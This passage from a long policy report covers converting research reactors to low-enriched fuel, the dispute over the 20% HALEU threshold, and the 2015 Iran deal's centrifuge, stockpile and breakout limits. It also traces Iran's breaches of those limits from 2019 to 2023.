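| BR2 | Belgium | 1961 | 100 MW | aluminide |
| MIT reactor | United States | 1958 | 6 MW | aluminide |
| National Bureau of Standards Reactor | United States | 1967 | 20 MW | oxide |
| University of Missouri reactor | United States | 1966 | 10 MW | aluminide |
| Advanced Test Reactor | United States | 1967 | 250 MW | aluminide |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | United States | 1965 | 100 MW | oxide |

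The sixth entry on the American list is a low-power assembly attached to the Advanced Test Reactor. In 2016 officials expected the six conversions between 2026 and 2032, starting with Missouri. In June 2026 the regulator and NNSA were still discussing how to qualify the fuel for the MIT, Missouri and standards-bureau reactors, according to the notice for the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). The American reactors will average about 65 years old when they convert, so the National Academies committee urged the government to plan their replacements as well.

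The committee also proposed running all six American reactors on silicide fuel at 45% enrichment until the better fuel was ready. This would halve the uranium-235 content of their fuel without reducing performance. Kuperman objected that operators would resist changing fuel twice, and that designers might build new reactors around the 45% fuel. He also thought the US Navy, which was looking into LEU for ship reactors, would never go below the level that research reactors used. His argument implies that the 20% line is valuable partly because everybody recognises it, and that a compromise at 45% might have become the new standard.

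### FRM II and the conditional promise

Germany made a compromise of this kind when it licensed FRM II. The 2003 operating licence required the operator to convert the reactor by the end of 2010 to fuel enriched to no more than 50%, if a suitable fuel was available.

The condition mattered because conversion required denser fuel. FRM II's fuel contains about 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre in its densest zone. At 50% enrichment it would need about 5.6 grams, which is more than silicide can provide but well within the range expected of dispersed uranium–molybdenum. That fuel failed, and the deadline passed without a conversion. Enrichment below 20% requires about 14 grams, which only monolithic fuel reaches. Calculations in November 2022 showed that FRM II could in theory run on monolithic fuel without changing the outer shape of its fuel element.

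In June 2024 the Bavarian Administrative Court ruled against environmentalists who had challenged FRM II's continued use of HEU. It read the licence as requiring conversion once the new fuel was "developed, qualified, and industrially available", as quoted by MLZ, the research centre at the reactor, and found that this had not yet happened. FRM II's *The way to conversion* dates the final ruling, by the Federal Administrative Court, to August 2025. FRM II may therefore use HEU until its replacement fuel is ready.

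The operator, the Technical University of Munich (TUM), says it applied for permission to convert as planned. The German newspaper taz disputes this in *Forschungsreaktor in Bayern*, citing the Bavarian government's answer to a Green member of the state parliament. A 2020 agreement required the university to submit a full application with supporting documents by the end of 2025, but it sent only a short letter without the technical papers. By taz's count, this was the third conversion agreement that Bavaria had failed to keep.

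The technical work has nonetheless advanced. TUM (2025) reported that monolithic LEU plates had withstood two cycles of irradiation in Belgium's BR2 reactor under conditions like those in FRM II. In November 2026 the French manufacturer Framatome announced that it had made the first two full-size plates, using depleted uranium (uranium with less than the natural 0.7% uranium-235) to prove the manufacturing method. A test assembly containing LEU should go into a reactor in 2028. Each round of testing takes about four to six years from design to final examination, and the rounds must be done one after another. Abendzeitung's *Sechs Jahre Stillstand am Forschungsreaktor Garching* puts the first usable fuel in the early 2030s.

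FRM II has been idle since 2020 for reasons unrelated to its enrichment. It shut down at the start of the pandemic and has since been waiting for a new central channel, which holds the fuel element. TUM ordered the replacement in 2013. In September 2026 the reactor still had no restart date and its spent fuel pool was almost full, according to a news agency report in Antenne Bayern's *Atommüll für Ahaus*.

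A reactor's owner has little reason to hurry if it must convert only once a suitable fuel is available. TUM has nevertheless spent years developing the fuel, and the setbacks of 2004 and 2013 were genuine technical failures. The case shows how hard it is to tell a technical obstacle from reluctance when the party bound by a limit also does much of the work needed to meet it.

### Why owners agreed

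The National Academies committee observed that reactor operators and non-proliferation officials often have conflicting goals. Operators want as many neutrons as possible at a predictable cost, and conversion by itself gives them neither. Most operators who converted did so because governments dealt with their objections and, in many cases, controlled their fuel supply.

The conversion programme spent decades working on denser fuels so that operators would not have to accept a much weaker reactor. NNSA and its partners developed a new fuel for one small facility at Kyoto, which kept its performance and can now run a wider range of experiments. The project took more than ten years.

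Governments also paid for conversion. A 1986 NRC rule requires licensed American research reactors to convert only if suitable LEU fuel and federal funding are available. In Germany, Bavaria pays to implement the FRM II conversion and shares the research costs with the federal government, while the EU supports some of the work. Operators remain worried about costs after conversion. The National Academies committee found no credible estimate of the new fuel's cost and thought the available estimate assumed too few rejected plates.

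Suppliers could also attach conditions. A 1992 US law allowed exports of HEU for reactor fuel only if no suitable LEU fuel existed, the United States was developing one for that reactor, and the buyer promised to convert once it was available. An operator without a domestic source of HEU had to plan for conversion or find another supplier. FRM II got its uranium from Russia, taz reports. Russia can make its own HEU and needs no foreign permission to use it. American export conditions therefore did not constrain FRM II or Russia's own reactors, the two best-known gaps in the programme. Chip exporters have similar leverage, which would also weaken if buyers can go elsewhere.

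Finally, the suppliers took back the old fuel. Spent HEU is expensive to guard and hard to dispose of, so owners benefited from its removal. The United States set up its return programme explicitly to encourage conversion. By the end of 2014, it had taken back 1,264 kilograms of HEU of American origin, and 2,121 kilograms of Russian origin had gone back to Russia. A third programme had removed 1,825 kilograms of HEU and plutonium that the other two did not cover. Russia and the United States continued this work for a while after their relations worsened, and 37 kilograms of HEU left Kazakhstan for Russia in December 2014.

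### Where the 20% line comes from

The conversion programme accepts uranium enriched to just below 20%. In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) traced the origin of that limit. R. Scott Kemp, the lead author, also studied low-enriched fuel for Arak.

In 1954 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory assessed uranium at various enrichments for the Atomic Energy Commission, which was deciding what to export. The commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was not usable in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The original rule allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would have cost more, but limited the quantities to below the level of concern.

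After a new study in the mid-1960s, the commission dropped the limit on amount from its domestic security rules, exempting any quantity of uranium enriched below 20%. In 1979 the NRC adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its physical protection rule. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU was rare at the time, that a single research reactor held too little to matter, and that regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible. The commission's advisers also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made HALEU seem a minor worry. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons.

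The 20% enrichment limit has worked reasonably well for research reactors because a converted core contains only a small quantity of low-enriched uranium. However, enriching uranium to 19.75% already takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

### The dispute over large quantities of HALEU

Companies developing new power reactors want to use HALEU in far larger amounts. Many smaller and more advanced designs need more highly enriched fuel than today's power reactors do, and most designers favour 19.75%. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates that these projects require hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

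Kemp and colleagues argue that the 20% line fails at this scale because the practical limit for weapons lies below it. They warned that a single power reactor might hold enough HALEU for a weapon, and that a country with such fuel could move to a bomb too quickly for other governments to respond. They asked Congress to order a new review by weapons laboratory experts, with an independent check, and proposed keeping power reactor fuel below about 10% to 12%. For fuel above that range, they wanted large quantities to have the same protection as HEU, which guards must prevent from being stolen. Today's highest standard for HALEU requires only that guards detect a theft early.

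The American Nuclear Society (2024) rejected the case in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion, and credited IAEA safeguards with much of this. It considered a HALEU weapon very difficult to engineer, and impossible to make from some types of fuel. It also opposed the United States changing an international threshold alone, and objected that the paper named a new limit before the review it called for had begun.

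The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes mostly from research reactors holding small quantities, and Kemp and colleagues accept that small quantities posed little danger. The Society's objection about process is stronger. States have written the 20% limit into international safeguards, and if one country changed it alone, others could ignore the change or choose their own limits. The technical disagreement is hard to settle in public because the relevant studies are classified.

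Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, replied in January 2025. She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors in judging the risk, but did not endorse a new threshold (NNSA, 2025). Her list is close to the 1954 rule, which also considered quantity. She noted that both sides had called for NNSA to evaluate the risk, and said it was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), by IPFM, a group of independent experts on fissile materials, attributed this decision to the *Science* article.

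According to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the Department of Energy has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU production capacity in the United States, although estimates of future demand vary. Each plant and reactor designed for 19.75% enrichment will make it more expensive to lower the limit.

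## The 2015 Iran deal's limits on centrifuges and cascades

An enrichment plant is harder to restrict than a research reactor, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and weapons material. A limit on size does not separate the two uses either, because fueling a power reactor takes far more enrichment work than making the material for a bomb. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, a year's fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs about 100,000 separative work units, and a plant that could supply it could also make the material for about 25 bombs.

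The negotiators therefore left Iran a plant with about a twentieth of the capacity needed to fuel the Bushehr reactor, while Russia supplied the reactor's fuel. The US government judged the limits on this plant mainly by Iran's breakout time. Moniz (2015), then US energy secretary, told senators that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

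### How much work enrichment takes

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a richer product and a poorer remainder, called tails. Engineers calculate the separative work from the mass and the uranium-235 share of each:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of that uranium that are uranium-235. V assigns a value to uranium based on its enrichment, and ln is the natural logarithm. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t) and T = F − P.

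A plant that makes one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves tails of 0.3% needs 218 kilograms of feed and produces 217 kilograms of tails. The three terms come to 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. The table shows how much of this work the operator has done when the uranium reaches each level.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of total |
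|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 30 kg | 140 SWU | 73% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the work comes early because the plant processes much more material at low enrichment. The shares in the table assume that the later steps leave tails at the level of natural uranium, which the operator feeds back into the plant. If the operator strips these tails down to 0.3% as well, the shares are 64% and 90%. The 90% figure agrees with the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), which puts enrichment to 20% at about 90% of the effort.

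Producing low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. If the deal had limited only Iran's centrifuges, Iran could have stockpiled this uranium for years and then needed only brief further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

### Natanz: the number of machines and their layout

Paragraph 27 of Annex I, as published by the EEAS, limited Iran for ten years to enriching uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, in no more than 30 cascades at Natanz "in their current configurations". Iran had previously installed nearly 18,500 IR-1s and about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m, according to *Uranium*, the enrichment chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal. About 9,900 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium.

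The limit on the number of centrifuges caps how much work the plant can do in a year, while the limits on their configuration restrict how well it could enrich uranium to other levels. Engineers lay out a cascade for a particular range of enrichment. Iran had laid out the cascades at Natanz to make low-enriched uranium, so they would have been inefficient at making highly enriched uranium. Iran could have changed the layout, but this would have taken time, and inspectors could enter the buildings every day.

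Paragraph 28 capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years, and paragraph 67 allowed the IAEA to install instruments that measure enrichment continuously. Without the cap, Iran could legally have done more than 90% of the enrichment work for a bomb by enriching to just under 20%. Paragraph 72 also made Natanz Iran's only enrichment site for 15 years, so enrichment anywhere else would have violated the deal at any level.

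Paragraph 29 required Iran to move its surplus centrifuges to a separate hall at Natanz, where the IAEA would monitor them continuously. Iran also had to remove some of the equipment that made them work as cascades, including valves, pressure sensors, the sub-headers (pipes that carry uranium gas to and from groups of machines) and the inverters that supply electricity at the frequency the rotors need. Reinstalling a centrifuge would therefore not have been enough to restart it.

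Iran could use stored IR-1s as spare parts, but only to replace failed machines one for one. Under paragraph 30, the IAEA had to confirm each failure before Iran removed the machine. Otherwise Iran could have falsely reported breakdowns to withdraw working centrifuges from storage.

### Research that yields no enriched uranium

Iran insisted on continuing to develop better centrifuges. The annex allowed small-scale research but tried to keep it from producing anything useful for a bomb. Paragraph 32 required Iran to do this research without accumulating enriched uranium. Paragraph 39 required welded pipework on test cascades of the IR-6 and IR-8, Iran's most advanced models, to recombine the enriched and depleted streams before anyone could withdraw either. Researchers could still measure how well the machines separated the isotopes, but only natural uranium came out.

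Other clauses limited the scale of testing:

- Iran could test the IR-4 in cascades of up to 10 machines, and the IR-5 only as a single machine.
- It could test groups of 30 IR-6s or IR-8s only after eight and a half years.
- It had to put its two cascades of 164 advanced machines, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, into storage.
- It needed the Joint Commission's approval for ten years before building a prototype of any new type, although it could design one on a computer.

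Paragraph 41 went furthest in disabling equipment. It required Iran to remove the rotors from one IR-1 cascade at the pilot plant, inject epoxy resin into the pipes, and take out the controls and electrical systems. The hardened resin made the pipes useless, so Iran would have had to replace them as well as the rotors to run the cascade again. The negotiators required this for only one cascade, and the thousands of surplus machines at the main plant went into storage in working order.

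### Fordow: removing the links between cascades

Iran's other enrichment plant, at Fordow, lies deep underground, which makes it hard to attack. Paragraph 45 banned uranium enrichment and all nuclear material there for 15 years. Under paragraphs 46 to 48, Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1s in one wing, which it would convert into a research centre, but had to clear the other wing completely. Iran removed more equipment there than at Natanz, including the stations that feed uranium into the cascades and withdraw it.

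The 1,044 machines made up six cascades. Iran and Russia were to adapt two of them to separate isotopes of other elements for medicine and industry. The other four could stay in place, eventually idle, but without the pipework for "crossover tandem connections", which join cascades so that one can further enrich the output of another. JINSA's *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran* describes how Iran joined cascades in this way to reach 20% enrichment before its 2013 interim agreement with the six governments. JINSA, a Washington group critical of the deal, wanted inspectors to confirm that the connecting tubes at Natanz also stayed out.

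This clause limits only the connections between groups of machines. By itself it would have given little protection, since Iran could have installed new pipes. At Fordow it reinforced a ban on uranium in the building. Inspectors could check compliance daily, and sampling could help them enforce the ban.

### The stockpile

Paragraph 56 limited Iran's stock for 15 years to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use) enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Moniz put the existing stock at the equivalent of almost 12,000 kilograms, so Iran had to dispose of nearly 98% of it.

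The stockpile limit also constrained the plant's daily work. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, estimated that about 5,000 IR-1s would produce some 100 kilograms of this gas each month. Iran would reach the ceiling in about three months and then have to stop enriching, sell the surplus abroad or dilute it to natural uranium. Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, took no position on whether Congress should support the deal. He thought stopping was the only choice that matched Iran's practical needs, because it would have no use for the material for years.

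Fuel was the main complication, because uranium is still enriched after a factory presses it into pellets. Paragraph 59 exempted fuel made in Russia for Russian-supplied reactors from the limit. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a technical group of the Joint Commission agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. Iran also had to convert its remaining material enriched to between 5% and 20% into fuel plates for its Tehran research reactor, dilute it or send it abroad. Foreign governments would supply any replacement in lots of about 5 kilograms, sending each new lot only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had used the last one.

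### Rotors, uranium ore and secret plants

A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges and uranium, and the annex tracked both.

The rotor is the spinning part of a centrifuge and one of the hardest to make. Under paragraphs 79 and 80, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. Inspectors could count and number these parts for 20 years. Iran also had to declare the machines used to make them, which the IAEA could monitor continuously. Under paragraphs 61 to 63, Iran could make centrifuges only for purposes the deal allowed. It could build new IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500 or below. From the end of year 8, it could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors, and after year 10 it could make them with rotors.

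The IAEA would also track all uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, for 25 years. A state that wanted a secret plant would therefore have had to divert uranium and rotors from monitored supplies or find unmonitored sources of them. Paragraph 81 also limited Iran to gas centrifuges for ten years, which ruled out lasers and other enrichment methods.

Albright pointed out that inspectors could check every rotor on Iran's list but could not tell from this whether the list was complete. He noted that some experts thought Iran had made as many as 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, about three times the number it had installed. He wanted the IAEA to ask for records of imported materials, such as the special steel and carbon fibre that Iran could not make, and compare these records with the number of declared rotors.

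### Working out the one-year figure

The breakout calculation starts from the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that much 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram.

Iran would start with 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, each kilogram of uranium represents about 4.7 SWU, so the stockpile saves Iran about 940 SWU and leaves about 4,420 to do. The 5,060 permitted machines would finish that work in about ten and a half months if each did 1 SWU a year, or about eleven and a half months if each did 0.9.

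This sum assumes that the cascades work perfectly and that Iran starts without delay. Real cascades designed for LEU would lose some of the work, and changing them takes time, which is how the official estimate gets to a year. The same calculation also shows what happens if one limit is missing:

| Machines running | Enriched uranium at the start | Ideal breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 10.5 months |
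| 5,060 IR-1s | about 1,240 kg of gas at 3.67% | 3.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | about 190 kg of gas at 20% | 1 month |
| all machines installed before the deal | 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 2.4 months |

Cutting only the number of centrifuges or only the stockpile would have added little to the breakout time. The limit on enrichment level was equally necessary, because a fairly small amount of uranium enriched to 20% would have shortened that time to about a month. The calculation is less reliable for short breakout times. For all the centrifuges and LEU that Iran had before the deal, it gives less than a month, while the US government estimated two to three months. Nearly half of those centrifuges had not been running, and some delays in starting a breakout do not shrink as capacity grows.

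### Why published estimates differ

The US government's figure for the period before the deal was based on Iran's installed centrifuges, its stock of low-enriched uranium and a target of about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry’s Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Other analysts used similar methods, and Albright's group reached nearly the same result as the government when it made the same assumptions. The large disagreements came from different views about the stored centrifuges.

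Alan Kuperman, the advocate of converting research reactors, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2015 that the deal would yield a breakout time of about three months. He called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would use only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges and leave some 14,000 others in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepted that Iran would use the stored centrifuges but objected that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of them takes considerable time. Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* gave the article a mock prize for confusing the public debate. Kuperman (2015), in *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, replied that after three months the world could not rule out that Iran had a weapon.

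The simple calculation gives slightly under three months if all 19,000 machines run from the first day. Kuperman's figure is therefore plausible only if Iran can reinstall its stored centrifuges very quickly. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed that this would take 45 days, which a Belfer Center policy brief found plausible. Moniz told senators that reinstalling everything would take two to three years. Albright calculated that this meant reinstalling two or three cascades a month, and another government in the talks assumed no more than two.

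| Estimate | Breakout time | Assumption about the stored machines |
|---|---|---|
| Moniz | at least 12 months | reinstalling all of them takes years |
| Albright | 12–14 months | Iran reinstalls none |
| Albright | 9–10 months | Iran reinstalls IR-1s, two cascades a month |
| Albright | 6–7 months | Iran reinstalls IR-2ms first, two cascades a month |
| Belfer Center | 3 months or less | all 15,000 IR-1s are running, with some IR-2ms |
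| Kuperman | about 3 months | Iran uses the stored machines as well |

Albright's estimate of six to seven months was the most damaging to the official claim because it assumed that Iran would reinstall centrifuges slowly. An IR-2m does about four times as much work as an IR-1, so reinstalling about 1,200 of them would nearly double the plant's capacity within three months. He acknowledged that Iran had never run these cascades in the main plant and might have trouble with them. His result also shows that the time needed to reinstall every machine matters little if Iran reinstalls the best ones first.

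Smaller differences come from assumptions about the ordinary machines. The Wisconsin Project's figures imply that an IR-1 produces about 0.8 SWU a year, compared with the official 1.0. The lower figure would add almost three months to the ideal calculation. Some analysts also assume that Iran could make a weapon with less than 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The Arms Control Association points out that after a breakout Iran would still have to make the uranium into a weapon, which former US officials thought might take about a year. It adds that a government would be unlikely to risk war for one untested bomb. These are good reasons not to read a one-year breakout time as a prediction that Iran could have a bomb in a year. Breakout time is still useful for comparing limits, because inspectors can see enrichment at a declared plant more easily than any other stage.

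### Measuring a machine's output

Iran planned to replace its IR-1s with more powerful models after year 10. A limit on the number of machines would then have done little to limit total output, so paragraph 55 called for an agreed way to measure the output of each type. EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016) set out the method.

The parties rated the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year, based on past experience, but inspectors would test the two more advanced models in working cascades. The IAEA would pick a cascade at random, check that its layout was normal and every machine was running, and have Iran feed it natural uranium. After nine hours of steady operation, Iran would collect everything that came out over the next three hours. Both sides would weigh the product and tails, and each would analyse half of the samples. They would then calculate the separative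 work, divide it by the number of machines and scale the result up to a year.

Iran and the IAEA would repeat the test at flows 15% above and 15% below normal, and run the whole set twice. The official figure would be the average of the two results at normal flow. If they could not resolve a disagreement, the IAEA would refer it to the Joint Commission. In years 11 to 13, they would repeat the measurements every eight months.

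Iran's long-term enrichment plan used the results to set how many IR-4 centrifuges Iran could install. The plan was confidential, but the Associated Press obtained a copy, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quoted it in detail. By the end of year 13, Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, or 2,500 if each produced 5 SWU or more. Between those outputs, the number allowed would fall as output rose. Both limits work out to about 12,500 SWU a year, so the plan in effect limited total capacity rather than the number of machines.

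The Institute noticed that this limit stopped working for centrifuges that did more than 5 SWU a year. The number of machines would not fall below 2,500, so the plant could reach 15,000 SWU a year with a 6 SWU model. Iran therefore had a reason to make its rotors spin faster, and the published rules did not seem to forbid it.

### When the limits expire

The periods in the annex start on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The table gives the main enrichment limits by duration.

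| Duration | Until | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | January 2026 | 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades; welded pipes on research cascades; approval for new prototypes; gas centrifuges only |
| 15 years | January 2031 | 3.67% enrichment; 300 kg stockpile; enrichment only at Natanz; no uranium at Fordow; monitoring of stored machines |
| 20 years | January 2036 | surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows |
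| 25 years | January 2041 | monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

The deal's limits on centrifuges had the shortest terms, and its monitoring measures had the longest. Iran also agreed to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, the stronger form of IAEA safeguards, and to apply it with no end date.

The limits were to loosen gradually between years 10 and 15. The Institute estimated that by the end of year 13 Iran's capacity would be about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the original limit, and that breakout time would fall to about four months. A year earlier, officials had told Albright to expect about six months. Iran's 300-kilogram and 3.67% limits would still apply and would slow further decline. Albright expected breakout time to shrink to days after year 15, because Iran planned to install thousands of advanced machines and resume enriching to nearly 20%.

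### The objections of 2015 and 2016

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. Albright accepted that for ten years any serious attempt to build a weapon would be slow and exposed to detection, but he doubted that the deal would prevent one in the long run. He compared it with the 1994 US agreement with North Korea. Ten years later, North Korea had renounced that agreement and was building weapons, and the United States had lost much of its influence. He proposed that Washington declare in advance that it would oppose a large Iranian enrichment programme, which he considered uneconomic and unnecessary.

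The deal's defenders replied that the alternative was worse. Kerry (2015), in *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony on the Iran Nuclear Deal*, argued that if the deal collapsed and Iran resumed its programme, there would be no inspectors and no worldwide sanctions. *Uranium* similarly argues that without an agreement, Iran could have cut its breakout time to weeks or days much sooner than under the deal. Both sides could be right, because the defenders were comparing the deal with no deal and Albright was asking whether it would achieve its stated purpose. The deal could achieve that purpose only if someone used the ten or fifteen years to negotiate a successor or to change what Iran wanted.

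The research clauses were disputed because they let Iran test advanced centrifuges during the deal's first 10 years. Under a ban on those models, Iran would have reached year 10 with only its weakest centrifuge in mass production. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* warned that the machines Iran could build from year 8 would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. Defenders could point to the ban on production-scale cascades and to the welded pipes. Iran's advanced models were also not certain to work. The IR-4 had performed poorly, partly because its carbon-fibre bellows tended to crack. The clauses stopped research from adding to the stockpile, but they did not stop Iran's engineers from learning from the tests.

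Critics also questioned why Iran could store its surplus centrifuges. JINSA wanted Iran to destroy them or move them to a remote site under IAEA control. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that they would be "only feet away" from where Iran would need them, although it accepted that inspectors would detect a breakout. Moniz and the Brookings article relied on the time Iran would need to reinstall them. Paragraph 70 also let inspectors watch the storage hall continuously for 15 years, so an attempt to remove the machines would have alerted other governments at once. But Albright's calculation suggests the warning time would have been closer to six months than twelve, and he urged the United States to negotiate for the IR-2ms to be dismantled in a way that made them hard to reuse.

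The objection grew stronger as Iran's machines improved. When governments discussed restoring the deal in 2022, Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, calculated that under the old storage rules Iran would put away about 3,070 centrifuges with the capacity of some 9,200 IR-1s, nearly twice the capacity of the machines it could keep running. They estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months. Misztal and Ruhe work for JINSA and opposed a return to the old terms, but their result is close to Albright's from 2015 and has the same cause, which is that paragraph 27 limited the machines Iran could run, while the breakout time also depended on the machines it could bring back from storage.

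## How Iran's cascade limits were undone, 2018 to 2026

Iran kept to the 2015 limits for about three and a half years, including the first year after the United States left the deal. It then breached them in steps, most of them announced in advance, and was enriching uranium to 60% less than two years after the first breach. IAEA inspectors dated most of these steps to the day, so their reports show how long each limit delayed Iran and how quickly outsiders learned of each breach.

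### The first breaches, 2019

In February 2018 the IAEA (2018) found no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, in 30 cascades that still had their agreed layout. President Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA* gives the next inspection results, with Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 123.9 kilograms, well below the ceiling, and its research on advanced centrifuges following the agreed plan. In May 2019, more than a year after the withdrawal, the IAEA reported that the number and layout of the Natanz cascades had not changed and that Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67%.

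On 8 May 2019, the anniversary of Trump's announcement, Iran said it would stop carrying out some of its commitments and claimed that the deal gave it the right to do so. President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would no longer observe the stockpile ceiling. He added that it would enrich uranium above 3.67% in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered the promised sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

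Iran passed the stockpile ceiling first. On 1 July the IAEA (2019) measured 205.0 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 (the uranium in 300 kilograms of gas). A week later Iran told inspectors that it was enriching to about 4.5%, and the IAEA confirmed the same day, using its online monitors, that the level was above the 3.67% limit.

These steps changed little by themselves. The US Institute of Peace described the summer's breaches as reversible and noted that Iran's stockpile was still many tonnes smaller than before the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* estimated that the breaches had shortened breakout time by about half a month.

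In the autumn of 2019, Iran breached the deal by taking two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges each, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, out of storage and reinstalling them at the Natanz pilot plant. It also began collecting enriched uranium there, which the research rules forbade, and ran several new types of centrifuge that the deal did not list. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, estimated that Iran's enrichment capacity had risen from about 4,550 to 6,200 SWU a year, or 36% more than the deal allowed.

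The deal banned uranium for 15 years at Fordow, an underground plant. On 5 November 2019 Iran asked the IAEA to have inspectors there the next day, when it brought uranium in. It began enriching on 9 November in two of the IR-1 cascades that the deal had left in place, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*. In January 2020 Iran announced that its programme no longer had any operational restrictions, but said it would cooperate with the IAEA "as in the past".

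### From 20% to 60%, and newer machines

Iran began enriching uranium to 20% on 4 January 2021 and to 60% on 17 April, six days after an incident at the main Natanz plant. Iran then kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a limited period, citing safety and security concerns. Under the calculation used for the 2015 limits, uranium at 60% has already had about 98% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material, compared with 92% at 20%.

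Iran was also filling the main hall at Natanz with newer centrifuges. The IAEA counted eight cascades of IR-2ms and IR-4s there in August 2021. By February 2023 it counted 28 cascades of IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s, half of them enriching uranium, and six additional cascades of IR-1s. Iran had installed between one and two cascades a month, which is slower than the two a month Albright assumed in 2015 when he estimated how fast Iran could reinstall its stored machines. This doesn't settle how fast Iran could have reinstalled them, because it was expanding a plant and not rushing to make a bomb.

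The 30 original IR-1 cascades kept their agreed layout until late 2022, when Iran added 120 centrifuges to some of them. The layout limit lasted about three years longer than the limits on stockpile, enrichment and Fordow, but it had long since stopped restraining Iran, which was enriching uranium to 20% and 60% in other cascades.

### The Fordow reconfiguration of January 2023

After restarting Fordow, Iran installed two cascades of IR-6s, each with 166 machines. It also linked the six older IR-1 cascades in three pairs to make uranium enriched to 20%, using the kind of pipework the deal had required it to remove.

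On 20 November 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would link the two IR-6 cascades as well and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement two days later. One of the two cascades had modified pipework that would make it easier to change the configuration. The IAEA told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more thoroughly.

Inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow on 16 January 2023. Later that day Iran changed how two cascades there were connected without telling the IAEA, and inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) describes the new arrangement as "substantially different" from the one Iran had declared. Iran was still enriching uranium from 5% to 60%.

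On 22 January inspectors took environmental samples, which pick up microscopic traces of material, at the point where Iran samples the plant's product. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. When the IAEA asked for an explanation, Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it began making 60% uranium in November, or when it replaced a feed cylinder. Inspectors had found a smaller discrepancy in April 2021, when samples taken days after Iran began enriching to 60% at Natanz showed up to 63%. Iran gave the same kind of explanation then.

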